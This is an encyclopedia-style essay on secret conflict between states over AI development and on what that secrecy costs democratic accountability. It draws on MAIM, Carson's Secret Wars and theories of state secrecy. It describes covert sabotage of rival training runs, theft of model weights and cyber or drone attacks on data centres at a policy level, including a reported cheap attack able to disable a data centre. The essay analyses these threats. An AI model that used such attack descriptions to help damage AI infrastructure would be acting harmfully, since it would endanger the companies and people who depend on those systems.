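# Secret conflict between states over AI development and its costs to democratic accountability

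## What a secret conflict over AI would consist of

A state that fears a rival's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) can speed up its own work, but it can also spy on the rival's AI companies, damage their equipment or software, and retaliate when the rival does the same. A secret conflict over AI is a series of such acts that neither government discusses publicly. Their silence may help them avoid a larger fight, but it also keeps voters and their representatives in a democracy from judging a policy they do not know about. Much of the subject is still hypothetical, and most of the evidence on how governments behave in secret conflicts comes from earlier ones that did not involve AI.

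Suppose that a company in a democracy spends four months training a new AI model. During training, software running on tens of thousands of chips adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) until it performs well. The finished model is barely better than the old one. The engineers find several possible causes but cannot confirm any of them, and the company's security staff begin to suspect an intruder. The national intelligence service has its own evidence, which it will not show the company, and concludes with moderate confidence that a rival state sabotaged the training. The head of government reads this conclusion but makes no statement, and neither does the rival government. The company tells its investors that the model needs more work.

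Secretly sabotaging a training run is technically plausible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that the outcome of a run is hard to predict even when nothing is wrong with it, which gives an attacker cover. Political plausibility depends on attribution, which means establishing, and sometimes announcing, who carried out an attack. The research institute RAND ran an exercise in which participants had to advise the US president after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, they favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. A spoiled training run is a smaller event than a global cyberattack, but a government that is only moderately confident about the culprit would have the same difficulty choosing a response.

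Both governments in the example have reasons to say nothing. If the injured government accused its rival, it would have to reveal how it knew and would face demands at home for retaliation. It may also be running its own operations against the rival's laboratories. The attacker gains little by confessing. Tacit mutual secrecy means that both rivals stay silent about hostile acts they both know of, without having agreed to do so. It requires the injured side to at least strongly suspect what happened. If the engineers had blamed the failure on bad luck, only the attacker would be keeping a secret.

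### Hostile acts and the ladder of escalation

An AI project is an effort to build a highly capable AI system, including its data centres, chips, software, model files and staff. Such a project is hard to hide. Researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory estimated the size of eleven leading data centres in the United States and China. One of them, the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws about 751 megawatts and runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). In the researchers' model of two competing nations, each tries to increase its own computing power, electricity, water, data and workforce, and can try to reduce the other's.

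A hostile act is theft, sabotage, cyberattack or physical attack by one state against another's AI project. A ban on selling chips to a rival does not count because it involves no break-in or attack, even though it may slow the rival more than sabotage could. Theft by a criminal gang or a company counts only if a state directs it, though outsiders often cannot tell who gave the orders.

The best-known account of where such acts might lead comes from Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI). They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state, while a state that built it and lost control would endanger everyone. A rival would therefore fear for its survival in either case, and would sooner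 disable the project than wait to see how it turned out. It would be able to do so because data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Burying them could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still leave them open to hackers and disloyal staff. Any state seeking sole control of superintelligence must therefore expect sabotage, which should deter it from trying.

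Hendrycks and his co-authors named this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They argue that MAIM is already the default relation between the leading AI powers, and that governments should take deliberate steps to keep it stable.

One of those steps is to make clear to each other how hostile acts rank in seriousness. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example ladder that starts with espionage, where one state gathers information about another's projects and people. Next is covert sabotage, which lowers the quality of a rival's training runs or makes its hardware less reliable while hiding the cause. Overt sabotage follows, with cyberattacks that visibly disrupt data centres or their power supply. Above that are physical (kinetic) attacks, which the three think are probably unnecessary. At the top are broader hostilities,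 such as an attack on many data centres at once or threats against things unconnected with AI. They place the theft of model weights on the same rung as covert sabotage. They do not explain why, but a likely reason is that a stolen model gives the thief the capability itself rather than a description of it.

Escalation is a rise in the violence, scope or stakes of a conflict. It includes both moving up the ladder and spreading along one rung, for instance from one spoiled training run to ten. Higher rungs are generally more visible. Spying and covert sabotage can stay hidden for years, while a fire at a data centre is obvious, although the attacker may still deny setting it. Hendrycks and his colleagues see this as an advantage of the lower rungs, where they think some cyberattacks can badly disrupt a project with "minimal diplomatic fallout". Some theorists of covert conflict similarly argue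 that secrecy helps rivals limit escalation.

Deterrence works only on a state that knows of the threat, so the proposal calls for each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge between the rivals. The acts themselves may remain deniable, so a government following the proposal would be open with its adversary about its willingness to attack but silent about the attacks. The other measures in the chapter on deterrence, such as inspections, remote sites for data centres and controls on chip smuggling, also concern other states and rogue actors, and none concerns what a legislature or an electorate should learn.

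Whether rivals would behave as MAIM predicts is disputed. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy restates the prediction as three claims leading to two conclusions and reviews the grounds for them. The argument could fail at several points. A state may not know how far its rival has got, or it may judge an attack more dangerous than the model it would stop. The victim may also retaliate and start again instead of giving up.

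Game theory offers some support for the pessimists. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, competing for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is usually defined as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. In such a game, each player does better by harming the other, whatever the other does, so both do harm even though both would be better off if neither did. Root finds that mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth, but that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium when the players meet only once. This result depends on the payoffs assumed in the model and does not show what states have done. A single-round game also cannot represent silence, because the injured player never gets a second move in which to retaliate or hold back.

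### Covert, clandestine, classified and openly secret acts

People use several words for state secrecy as if they were interchangeable, but they differ in what the government hides.

In a covert operation, the sponsor intends to hide or deny its role, even if everyone can see the effects. For example, the United States trained and equipped the force that landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and planned to deny its part, although the invasion itself could not be hidden. In a clandestine operation, the planners want the operation itself to go unnoticed. In the 1970s, American submarine crews placed recording devices on a Soviet naval cable in the Sea of Okhotsk, and the recordings were valuable only as long as the Soviet navy kept trusting the cable.

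"Classified" describes the legal status of information and applies to much that is neither covert nor clandestine. Governments with missile submarines openly say that the boats are on patrol but classify their positions. An open secret is a fact that many people know but no government acknowledges. Israel's nuclear arsenal is the usual example. Newspapers write about it freely, but no Israeli minister has to defend it in parliament as official policy.

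An operation can pass from one category to another. Hendrycks and his colleagues compare the covert sabotage of a training run to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Stuxnet began as a clandestine operation, when the centrifuges seemed merely to be breaking down. After security researchers found the code in 2010, the effects were public and only the sponsor remained hidden, which made the operation covert in the strict sense. Press reports soon named the United States and Israel, and the sponsorship became an open secret, though neither state officially acknowledged it. The spoiled training run in the example above might take the same course, with a different set of people unaware of the facts at each stage.

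### The four audiences, and accountability

A government in a conflict over AI can keep secrets from four main audiences: the rival, the legislature, the public, and other states and companies. It may have good reason to hide a fact from one of them but not from another.

Officials usually mention the rival when they defend secrecy. In tacit mutual secrecy, though, the rival already knows that an attack took place, so that fact is hidden mainly from the other three audiences. Some details may still be worth protecting from the rival, such as the method of the attack or the source that exposed it.

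Companies are an unusual audience here because they own the targets. The state ran the laboratories in a conflict over nuclear weapons, but private firms train the leading American AI models, so a firm may be the victim of a hostile act that its own government declines to explain to it. The government can also know less than the firms. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security, interviewed more than a hundred specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report on how the government might build and protect a superintelligence project. The report quotes a former researcher at a leading laboratory who said that "the government doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". It adds that American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, and that the Chinese government may therefore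 at times know more about OpenAI's advances than Washington does. This is the Harrises' inference, and they publish no evidence that would let a reader check it.

What legislators know can change policy. A former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, told the Harris brothers that if legislators knew how compromised one particular laboratory might be, many would want to "shut this all down". He meant that they would move the riskiest research out of poorly protected companies. The remark is anonymous and the laboratory's name is redacted. Still, it describes a decision that belongs to elected representatives, who could not make it because they did not know how compromised the laboratory might be.

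Democratic accountability has three necessary parts: officials must inform citizens or their representatives, officials must justify their conduct to them, and those citizens or representatives must be able to impose consequences. In the case of the spoiled training run, officials would have to tell at least some legislators that the intelligence service suspects a foreign state. They would also have to explain why the government neither accused the rival nor retaliated, or why it did retaliate. Consequences could be a vote to cut the agency's budget, the dismissal of a minister or defeat at an election. Information comes first, because nobody can demand reasons for a decision they have never heard of, but even fully informed legislators cannot hold anyone to account without the power to impose consequences.

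A government's duty to disclose covers the attacks it carries out as well as those it suffers. The government can meet this duty by informing representatives alone, so accountability does not require telling every voter every fact.

### What is on the public record

As of late 2026, there seems to be no confirmed public case of one state covertly sabotaging another's AI project. This is weak evidence of restraint, because a successful covert operation would leave nothing to report, and a victim that noticed one might prefer to say nothing. Rival AI powers might trade hidden attacks that both sides keep quiet about, or might already be doing so, but this remains a hypothesis. The public record does contain open attacks in wartime, claims that only a small circle can check, allegations of theft, and proposals.

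The open attacks are the best documented. On 1 March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran later threatened the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates but did not strike it, according to Help Net Security. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres of Yandex, the Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, expects the strikes to set back Russian AI work, because the sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers and Russia cannot easily replace the American-designed chips. He expects almost no effect on the global AI race, in which Russia is far behind.

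These were hostile acts high on the ladder, and the Ukrainian president discussed the effects of his country's strikes in public. Both took place in wars already under way, so the attackers had much less reason to fear that a visible strike would start one. They prove that data centres are vulnerable, but they are weak evidence of what the United States and China would do to each other in peacetime, or what they would admit to.

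The nearest thing to a report of peacetime sabotage is second-hand. In April 2025 TIME published two claims by the Harris brothers, who said they had heard about both incidents from national security officials and data centre operators. In the first, someone attacked an AI data centre belonging to a top American technology company and stole intellectual property. In the second, an attack on one component of a similar data centre would have shut down the whole facility for months if it had worked. The brothers named no attacker, company or date in the published claims, although readers may assume China was responsible because their report is about Chinese espionage. Criminals also steal intellectual property, and many groups besides states could afford some attacks on data centres. The brothers describe a potential attack, with its details redacted, that could disable a $2 billion data centre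 for at least six months for around $20,000.

Harris and Harris also assert that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, a judgement they draw from interviews. National security professionals told them there was a very real possibility that, when an American laboratory came close to superintelligence, China would copy what it needed and then sabotage the laboratory in some deniable way while Chinese companies finished the work. The brothers' recommendations differ in their effect on secrecy. They want data centres secure enough that any serious attack can be traced to its author, which would make a threat of retaliation credible. They also want any American superintelligence project to include, from the start, operations that disrupt similar projects abroad.

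There is more evidence of theft. The Harris brothers list several public reports, including ones that a Chinese hacking group tried to trick OpenAI employees into giving up access, that a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and that Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that opened sensitive cloud data. Only some of these cases directly involve AI projects, and they mention no state role in the engineer's case.

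The same uncertainty surrounds a more recent allegation. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused seven Chinese laboratories of attacking its systems over the previous eight months. It said Alibaba was responsible for more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, made through over 3,500 fraudulent accounts, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The alleged purpose was distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another to obtain some of its ability cheaply, without taking the model's files. Anthropic was accusing companies, so the allegation would describe a hostile act in the sense used here only if the Chinese state had directed them.

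The most explicit proposal came in *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, is a former White House official. The report starts from the assumption that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether it will arrive. It recommends that Washington use a scenario exercise to work out when and how it might intervene to stop China from building AGI. It also advises the government to prepare to steal the technology, or reconstruct it from the Chinese version, if China builds it first.

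TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, which relies on the South China Morning Post, quotes stronger passages from Stokes. They discuss sabotaging the leading state's AGI systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, with missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option. Stokes is also quoted as writing that such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", which is a conjecture about how Beijing would react. The article warrants some care because its headline presents the riskiest of several options as a plain recommendation, and because it describes Stokes as regarding AGI as inevitable, which contradicts CNAS's own summary.

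The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded to the CNAS report in *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, which called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that such ideas could become official policy through people who move between think tanks and government. It also complained that the mainstream American media had mostly ignored the report. CNAS has no authority to order an attack, and its proposals are not evidence that any government has adopted them.

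## When a democracy may keep a secret from its citizens

Anyone can read the CNAS proposals and object to them. A government that adopted them would have to keep details of its plans secret, because a rival would protect itself if it learned which data centre was the target or which software flaw the attackers meant to use.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, argues that policies that depend on secrecy pose a dilemma within democracy. To hold their leaders to account, citizens need to know what they are doing, but citizens may also want policies that would work badly, or not at all, if made public. The law professor Mark Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, sets out the choices that Thompson sees. A democracy could give up the policy, give up accountability for it, or try to keep both by revealing just enough for citizens to judge their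 officials.

Chinen's discussion of consent suggests that secrecy is not justified merely because citizens would have approved if asked, since people do not really agree to something if the other side has improperly withheld relevant facts. Someone who votes for a party that promises to keep the country ahead in AI has not agreed to secret attacks on a nuclear-armed rival, or to the retaliation that might follow.

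### Disclosure afterwards and debate in advance

Thompson proposes two ways of keeping both the policy and the accountability. One is disclosure after the fact, in which the government hides an operation for as long as it needs to, then publishes the facts so that citizens can judge the officials responsible. Chinen points out that disclosure can come decades too late to hold anyone to account, and that there may always be a reason to wait longer. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, and Japan might have changed its codes if the United States had revealed what it knew. Some historians argue that the secrecy also kept some relevant messages from American commanders in Hawaii, though others dispute this.

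Thompson's other answer is to debate the rules of secrecy in public before officials apply them. First-order secrecy hides the content of a policy or operation, such as the date of an attack. Second-order secrecy hides the fact that a secret or a policy of secrecy exists. Thompson accepts some first-order secrecy as long as citizens and their representatives can discuss whether it is justified. For example, drivers know that the police use unmarked cars, so they can demand an end to the practice even without knowing which cars those are.

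In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Thompson and Amy Gutmann turned this idea into a test. A government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that the details are secret. Citizens can then decide in advance whether they want the policy, and review the details later. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), by the political theorist Rahul Sagar, gives the example of secret prisons. Under the test, a government would need its citizens' approval to have such prisons, but would not have to discuss any particular one.

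The philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought secrecy could make an otherwise wrong action right, and that the enlightened few who understood this should keep the doctrine itself fairly secret. The legal philosopher David Luban calls this position "conspiratorial utilitarianism", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005). Officials would be following Sidgwick if they hid the existence of a sabotage policy because they thought voters would misunderstand it.

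Thompson admits that public debate about the rules fails where the controversial part of a decision is specific to one case, where officials cannot reveal that part without ruining the policy, and where the effects are irreversible. Sabotaging an AI project could easily meet all three conditions. Citizens might agree that their government may disable a rival's training run if superintelligence is only weeks away. But they could not judge whether the evidence about a particular run was good enough, and by the time they saw it the two countries might already be fighting. For such cases Thompson suggests only that trustworthy representatives review the facts in private, or that the public debate the policy in general terms. He concedes that neither usually provides adequate accountability.

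Officials often say that they have no time for such debates because the danger is too great. The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the deep secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, by arguing that self-preservation is a democracy's most fundamental business. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska replies in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that necessity cannot give a government authority to keep secrets. If a severe enough threat can override accountability, officials can lower the threshold each time an unforeseen threat appears, until the rule no longer constrains them. This objection has some force for AI, where almost every serious threat would be new.

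Mokrosinska does not rule out all secret action by officials. She borrows David Owen's distinction between justification, which rests on reasons that officials could give before acting, and vindication, in which an act remains wrong but the community has no reason to regret it. Citizens might later be glad that their government had secretly stopped a disaster, even though it had no authority to do so. They could reach that verdict only if they learned what happened, so a government that hopes for vindication must eventually disclose the facts.

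Secrecy has a better claim to authority when a published law permits it. In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), Mokrosinska argues that when legislators decide what information citizens may see, they also decide what the state may withhold. A law could therefore give democratic approval to secret operations against AI projects, if legislators understood what they were approving.

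### Kant's publicity principle

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test of an action's justice that does not depend on consent. He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim could not be public. A maxim is the rule on which someone acts, such as "I will break my promises when it suits me". The test is a thought experiment, so a government can pass it without publishing anything. Passing does not prove that a maxim is just, because, as Kant noted, a state with decisively superior power need not conceal its plans.

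One of Kant's examples is close to the sabotage of a rival's AI project. He considers whether a state may attack a neighbour that has become frighteningly powerful but has not yet injured it. Kant says no, because if the state announced this rule, the stronger neighbour would strike first and bring the danger sooner. Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that under MAIM, states would instead deter one another by making their readiness to sabotage known. Whether a declared policy of sabotage passes Kant's test therefore depends partly on whether the threat would deter the rival or provoke it.

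Kant's test also rules out plans that depend on surprise, even if they are just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a state planning a police operation against a local mafia. Announcing the date would ruin the operation, since the gangsters would hide, but that would not make the operation unjust. A plan to corrupt a particular training run on a particular night fails the test in the same way. A government could pass the test by instead describing its maxim as doing whatever national security requires, which it could announce without ruining its plans, however unjust the acts done under it. Kant did not specify how general a maxim should be, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an unsolved problem with the test.

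Luban suggests repairing the test by asking why publicity would defeat the policy. The defeat is a sign of injustice only if at least some of the reasons for it are morally justifiable. If a sabotage policy would fail because the rival's engineers would install better security, that shows only that the policy needed surprise. But it counts against the policy if it would fail because the government's own citizens would refuse to risk retaliation.

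A government may keep a policy secret for both reasons, and officials may not be honest with themselves about which matters more to them. One check is to ask whether they would still rather say nothing if they could tell citizens without the rival hearing. If so, surprise is not their real reason. Tacit mutual secrecy comes close to this situation in practice. The rival already knows of the attack, so the need for surprise cannot explain why the government hides the attack itself from its own voters.

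A thought experiment is also easy to pass when officials conduct it on their own policies. Sagar observes that an official who is completely convinced of a decision will almost always believe it would survive publicity. He considers giving officials a lie-detector test to check that they believe this, but points out that it could catch only dishonest officials, not mistaken ones.

### Overseers who depend on the executive

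Closed oversight, in which legislators or officials see classified facts but may not disclose them, is meant to let someone other than the executive judge whether secrecy is justified. Sagar's main objection, developed at length in his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), is that these overseers depend on the executive for what they know. According to a summary by GIWPS, an institute at Georgetown University, the book argues that lawmakers and judges often defer to the executive because they lack the relevant information and cannot tell how much harm releasing it would do.

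The executive runs the intelligence agencies and controls classification, so it can limit what its overseers see. It can do this even in the United States, where the law requires it to report covert operations to Congress. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned from the press that President George W. Bush had authorised wiretapping without warrants.

Judges can examine classified documents but rarely overrule the agencies. A review of Sagar's book in the Claremont Review of Books describes a case in which the CIA refused to reveal the size of a legal bill, arguing that an analyst could use it to work out the size and nature of an operation. Judge Malcolm Wilkey ruled for the agency because he thought a court lacked the expertise to second-guess it.

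Better access would not fully satisfy Sagar. Members of a secret committee cannot disclose secrets on their own, so the majority decides what stays hidden. A majority from the president's party may protect the president, while one from the opposing party may release or withhold facts for its own advantage. In either case, citizens cannot see the evidence, so they have no good reason to trust the committee more than they trust the executive.

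Sagar finds the same weakness in disclosure after the fact, because the executive also decides when disclosure has become harmless. In 2001, shortly before Ronald Reagan's papers were due for release, George W. Bush issued an order that allowed a sitting president to withhold the papers of past presidents. Historians expected Reagan's papers to contain material on the Iran-Contra affair, which had involved some members of Bush's administration.

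Sagar thinks democracies have in practice relied on leaks. Newspapers, not committees or courts, first exposed the wiretapping and the secret transfers of prisoners to other countries. He calls this "circumvention". It does not depend on the executive's good faith, but he thinks it has serious faults. A government that legalised leaking would be authorising its own staff to disobey it. Reporters and their sources are unelected, and the public cannot check an anonymous source's motives. Judith Miller of the New York Times used anonymous sources for reports on Iraqi weapons that helped make the case for war, and no such weapons were found. Other journalists later exposed her questionable use of sources, which Sagar takes as a sign that a competitive press can partly police itself.

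His defence of leaks is therefore qualified. According to a review quoted in Memex's *When are leaks legitimate?*, he would keep unauthorised disclosures illegal because no single official can know which of them will serve the public. But he allows officials to disregard the law under strict conditions, above all that the leak reveals real wrongdoing. The book's description on Hoopla, a digital library service, adds that the public must tolerate and sometimes celebrate such leaks, but should also be sceptical of them.

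The law professor David Pozen argues that the American executive deliberately tolerates many leaks. If so, leaks are a weaker check than they appear, because the executive can choose which ones to punish. In his reply, Sagar (2013) attributes weak enforcement against leakers largely to legal, technological and political limits on the executive.

Sagar may overstate how helpless overseers are. One of his examples is the American government's long refusal to publish even the total budget of its intelligence agencies. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, told Congress that disclosing a single figure would quickly lead to a debate about the details of the agencies' activities. The government has published an annual total since 2007 without having to describe the agencies' operations. The episode suggests that officials exaggerate the harm of disclosure, as Sagar fears, but also that legislators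 can sometimes force them to disclose information.

The executive also has less control over the facts in a conflict over AI than it did with wiretapping. Private companies own most of the American targets, so a committee investigating a spoiled training run could question the company's engineers as well as the intelligence service. Questioning companies would help much less with attacks the democracy carries out itself, because the physical evidence is in the rival's data centres and perhaps only a few dozen people at home know what happened. To investigate those attacks, a legislature would still depend heavily on the executive or on a leak.

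### How covert means affect a government's own decisions

Secrecy can also make the government's decisions worse. In *Covert Intervention as a Moral Problem*, Charles Beitz (1989) examined American covert action after the scandals of the mid-1970s and 1980s, and linked covert means to the misuse of executive authority. He thinks the crucial issue is whether any form of accountability could control the unauthorised use of executive power. He also cites the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies in the 1970s, which judged that covert operations were in basic tension with constitutional government.

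Covert means can distort a decision in at least two ways. A president who wants an open war usually has to ask legislators for money and explain the aims to people who may disagree, and weak arguments sometimes fail at this stage. A covert operation needs the agreement of far fewer people, most of whom already work for the president. A small group deciding whether to sabotage a training run might not include an independent AI researcher who could say that the run was nowhere near producing superintelligence.

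The other distortion comes from plausible deniability, the practice of keeping leaders ignorant of an operation so that they can credibly deny knowing about it. In the Iran-Contra affair, officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed some of the money to rebels in Nicaragua. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, testified that he had not told President Reagan about the payments to the rebels so that Reagan could deny knowledge of them. This protected Reagan but also denied him the chance to stop the payments, and voters could hardly hold him to account for a choice he had not made.

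Colby (1989) argued in the same issue of the journal that a democracy needs some secrets even in peacetime, and that covert action is acceptable if it serves self-defence and is proportionate. Beitz objected that Colby's idea of self-defence was "extremely elastic". That idea would have to stretch further to cover attacking an AI model that does not yet exist because of what its owner might do with it.

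In *Imposing a Standard*, the intelligence scholar Gregory Treverton (1989) proposed more practical questions for a president considering a covert action. Could it withstand exposure while under way? Does it contradict the country's open policy? What signal will it send, and to whom? What happens if the first attempt fails? A president can answer these questions in private, but the first two at least require imagining what citizens would think.

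### A declared policy, an undeclared policy and a false denial

Suppose a democracy wants to be able to sabotage rival AI projects. It could pass a law that permits sabotage under stated conditions, while keeping each operation secret. It could run the same operations without announcing a policy, and answer every question with "no comment". Or it could run them while a minister tells parliament that the country does not sabotage foreign AI projects.

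| Test | Declared policy, secret operations | Undeclared policy | False denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens can debate the policy in advance | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Citizens can review operations later | Passes if the law sets a date | Depends on officials or leaks | Depends on officials exposing their own lie, or on leaks |
| Kant's publicity principle | Depends on whether the threat deters or provokes | Depends on the reason for silence | Fails |
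| Treverton's question about open policy | Passes | Passes if no public statement conflicts with it | Fails |

The declared policy is the best of the options for democratic accountability because it keeps only first-order secrets, which hide the details of particular operations but not the policy itself. Citizens know what their government is prepared to do and can vote against it. They still cannot judge a particular operation before it happens, so the law would need to set a date for disclosure and provide some form of closed oversight until then. Public approval also does not make the policy just, since the people most likely to suffer from the sabotage live in the rival state and have no vote.

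Someone can approve of covert operations in general and still object to attacking a nuclear-armed state's most valued technology. This is a problem for defenders of an undeclared policy who might say it is enough that citizens know their intelligence services carry out covert operations. Under Luban's version of Kant's test, the policy might pass if the government kept it secret only to stop the rival from improving its defences, but it would fail if the government stayed silent because its voters would have good reason to object.

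The false denial fails Kant's test because nobody would believe a government's denials if it announced its rule, "we will deny sabotage whenever that is useful". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem with courts that secretly aim at peace while letting people think they aim at justice, and argues that a more general rule permitting such deception could be public and still work. That seems less plausible for denials of sabotage, since anyone who knew even the general rule would have reason to doubt each denial.

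Lying is worse than silence, even when both leave citizens ignorant of the same facts. A citizen who hears "no comment" knows that there may be something to find out and can ask for an inquiry or vote for a candidate who promises one, but a citizen who believes a false denial has no reason to do either. The lie adds second-order secrecy by hiding the fact that there is a secret. It also gives citizens false grounds for their own judgments, which is why Gutmann and Thompson regard a government's deceptive argument for war as a failure of respect for citizens. When two states both know of a past attack and tacitly keep it secret, a minister who denies it misleads mainly the people to whom the minister is supposed to answer.

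A government's silence can be wrong. Poland's government refused to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons on Polish territory, and its silence shielded a serious abuse. Silence can also mislead when a government's other statements have encouraged a false belief. If a government campaigned for a treaty against AI sabotage while carrying out such sabotage, its "no comment" would have much the same effect as a lie.

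A government that wants to keep its attacks secret without lying must also refuse to comment on attacks it did not carry out. If it denied those, "no comment" on any other attack would amount to a confession. But refusing to comment when it was innocent could be dangerous if a rival's data centre burned down by accident and the rival demanded to know who had done it.

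## How secrecy is supposed to prevent escalation

A government might accept the democratic costs of secrecy if silence kept a conflict from growing into a war. The political scientist Austin Carson made the fullest case that it can in *Secret Wars* (2018), a history of foreign powers that intervened covertly in other countries' wars, from Spain in the 1930s to Iraq after 2003. His cases involve pilots, troops and weapons, so the step to AI is an inference. Applied to two states that sabotage each other's AI projects, the argument would run as follows:

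1. When people learn that a foreign state has attacked their country, they press their leaders to retaliate, perhaps more harshly than the leaders think wise.
2. If neither government mentions the attack, the leaders escape most of this pressure and can respond mildly or not at all.
3. An attacker that hides its role, and a victim that does not expose it, also show each other that they want to keep the conflict limited.
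4. A conflict that both sides keep silent about will therefore stay smaller than the same conflict would in public.

The conclusion concerns how far a conflict grows once it has begun. It leaves open whether secrecy makes states more willing to begin one.

Carson borrows part of his theory from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre in which people keep up a performance for an audience and go backstage to do whatever would spoil it. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) explains that in Carson's version the audience is the domestic public and the performance is a limited war. Rivals can break its limits backstage, and each protects the other's secret because both want the performance to continue. Carson calls this "collusion", though it is mostly tacit.

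### Soviet pilots in the Korean War

Carson's best-known case is the air war over Korea. After North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the United States led a United Nations force against it. The Soviet Union claimed to be staying out of the fighting, but Soviet crews took part in every major air battle from late 1950 until the spring of 1953. According to John Schuessler in H-Diplo | ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a set of scholarly reviews with a reply by Carson, an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel served in air combat and anti-aircraft roles, and Soviet records credit them with shooting down 1,097 enemy aircraft. Air forces often overcount their victories, so the number of aircraft may be too high.

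The Soviet air force painted Chinese and North Korean markings on its fighters and kept its pilots away from areas where the enemy might capture them. This did not fool American intelligence for long. In memos from late 1951 and early 1952, US agencies described a "de facto air war" with the Soviet Union, according to Winter-Levy. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved, with more than 150 aircraft flying combat missions a day. The American government kept this from the public, and the documents remained classified for decades.

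An announcement would have put President Truman in a difficult position. The Soviet fighters flew from bases in China, and some American generals and politicians already wanted to bomb targets there. Voters who learned that Soviet pilots were killing Americans would have had a strong reason to agree. But bombing the bases would have meant openly attacking the forces of the Soviet Union, which had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. In an earlier article on the air war, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), Carson argues that concealment let both sides exceed the war's limits without creating pressure to escalate that would be hard to resist.

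The war stayed in Korea, but secrecy was not the only possible reason. Both governments also had military reasons to avoid a larger war, and the Soviet Union had political reasons to hide its role. The Hudson Institute's review of *Secret Wars* points out that a government may hide an intervention because it would contradict propaganda presenting the country as peaceful.

China's part in the same war fits Carson's argument less well. China sent an army far too large to hide, and called the soldiers volunteers. Americans knew they were fighting China, yet Truman did not extend the war to Chinese territory. Leaders could therefore resist pressure to escalate even when the public knew who the enemy was. A defender of Carson could answer that an open fight with the Soviet Union would have been much more dangerous, and that the label "volunteers" was a partial cover.

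### Public pressure after a known attack

In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) used a survey experiment to measure support for retaliation after a hypothetical attack. They varied whether the attack was cyber or physical, how much damage it did, when the victim discovered it and how certain the victim was about the culprit. Support was high whatever the scale of the attack, which fits the claim that known attacks create pressure to retaliate. But for both cyber and physical attacks, support was lower when the victim discovered the attack late or was unsure who did it.

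Hedgecock and Sukin found that covertness contributed more to the level of support than any other feature they varied. In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) describe the effect of certainty as large. They also note that the experiment was limited because respondents saw only a short statement by the victim's government, with no other evidence and no response from the accused state.

The spoiled training run described earlier was discovered late, and the culprit was uncertain. Both features reduce support for retaliation. If the government published its intelligence service's assessment, voters might demand less retaliation than they would after an obvious attack. Publicity would then be less dangerous than Carson's argument implies, provided that officials were honest about their doubts.

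Other studies suggest that people treat cyberattacks as less serious than physical ones. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider's *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019) found that the public was less likely to support retaliation against a cyber operation than against a physical attack with the same effects. A firebreak here is a threshold between cyber conflict and conventional war that people are reluctant to cross. In Leal and Musgrave's *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (2023), Americans favoured answering cyberattacks in kind, but became more willing to escalate as the economic damage and casualties increased.

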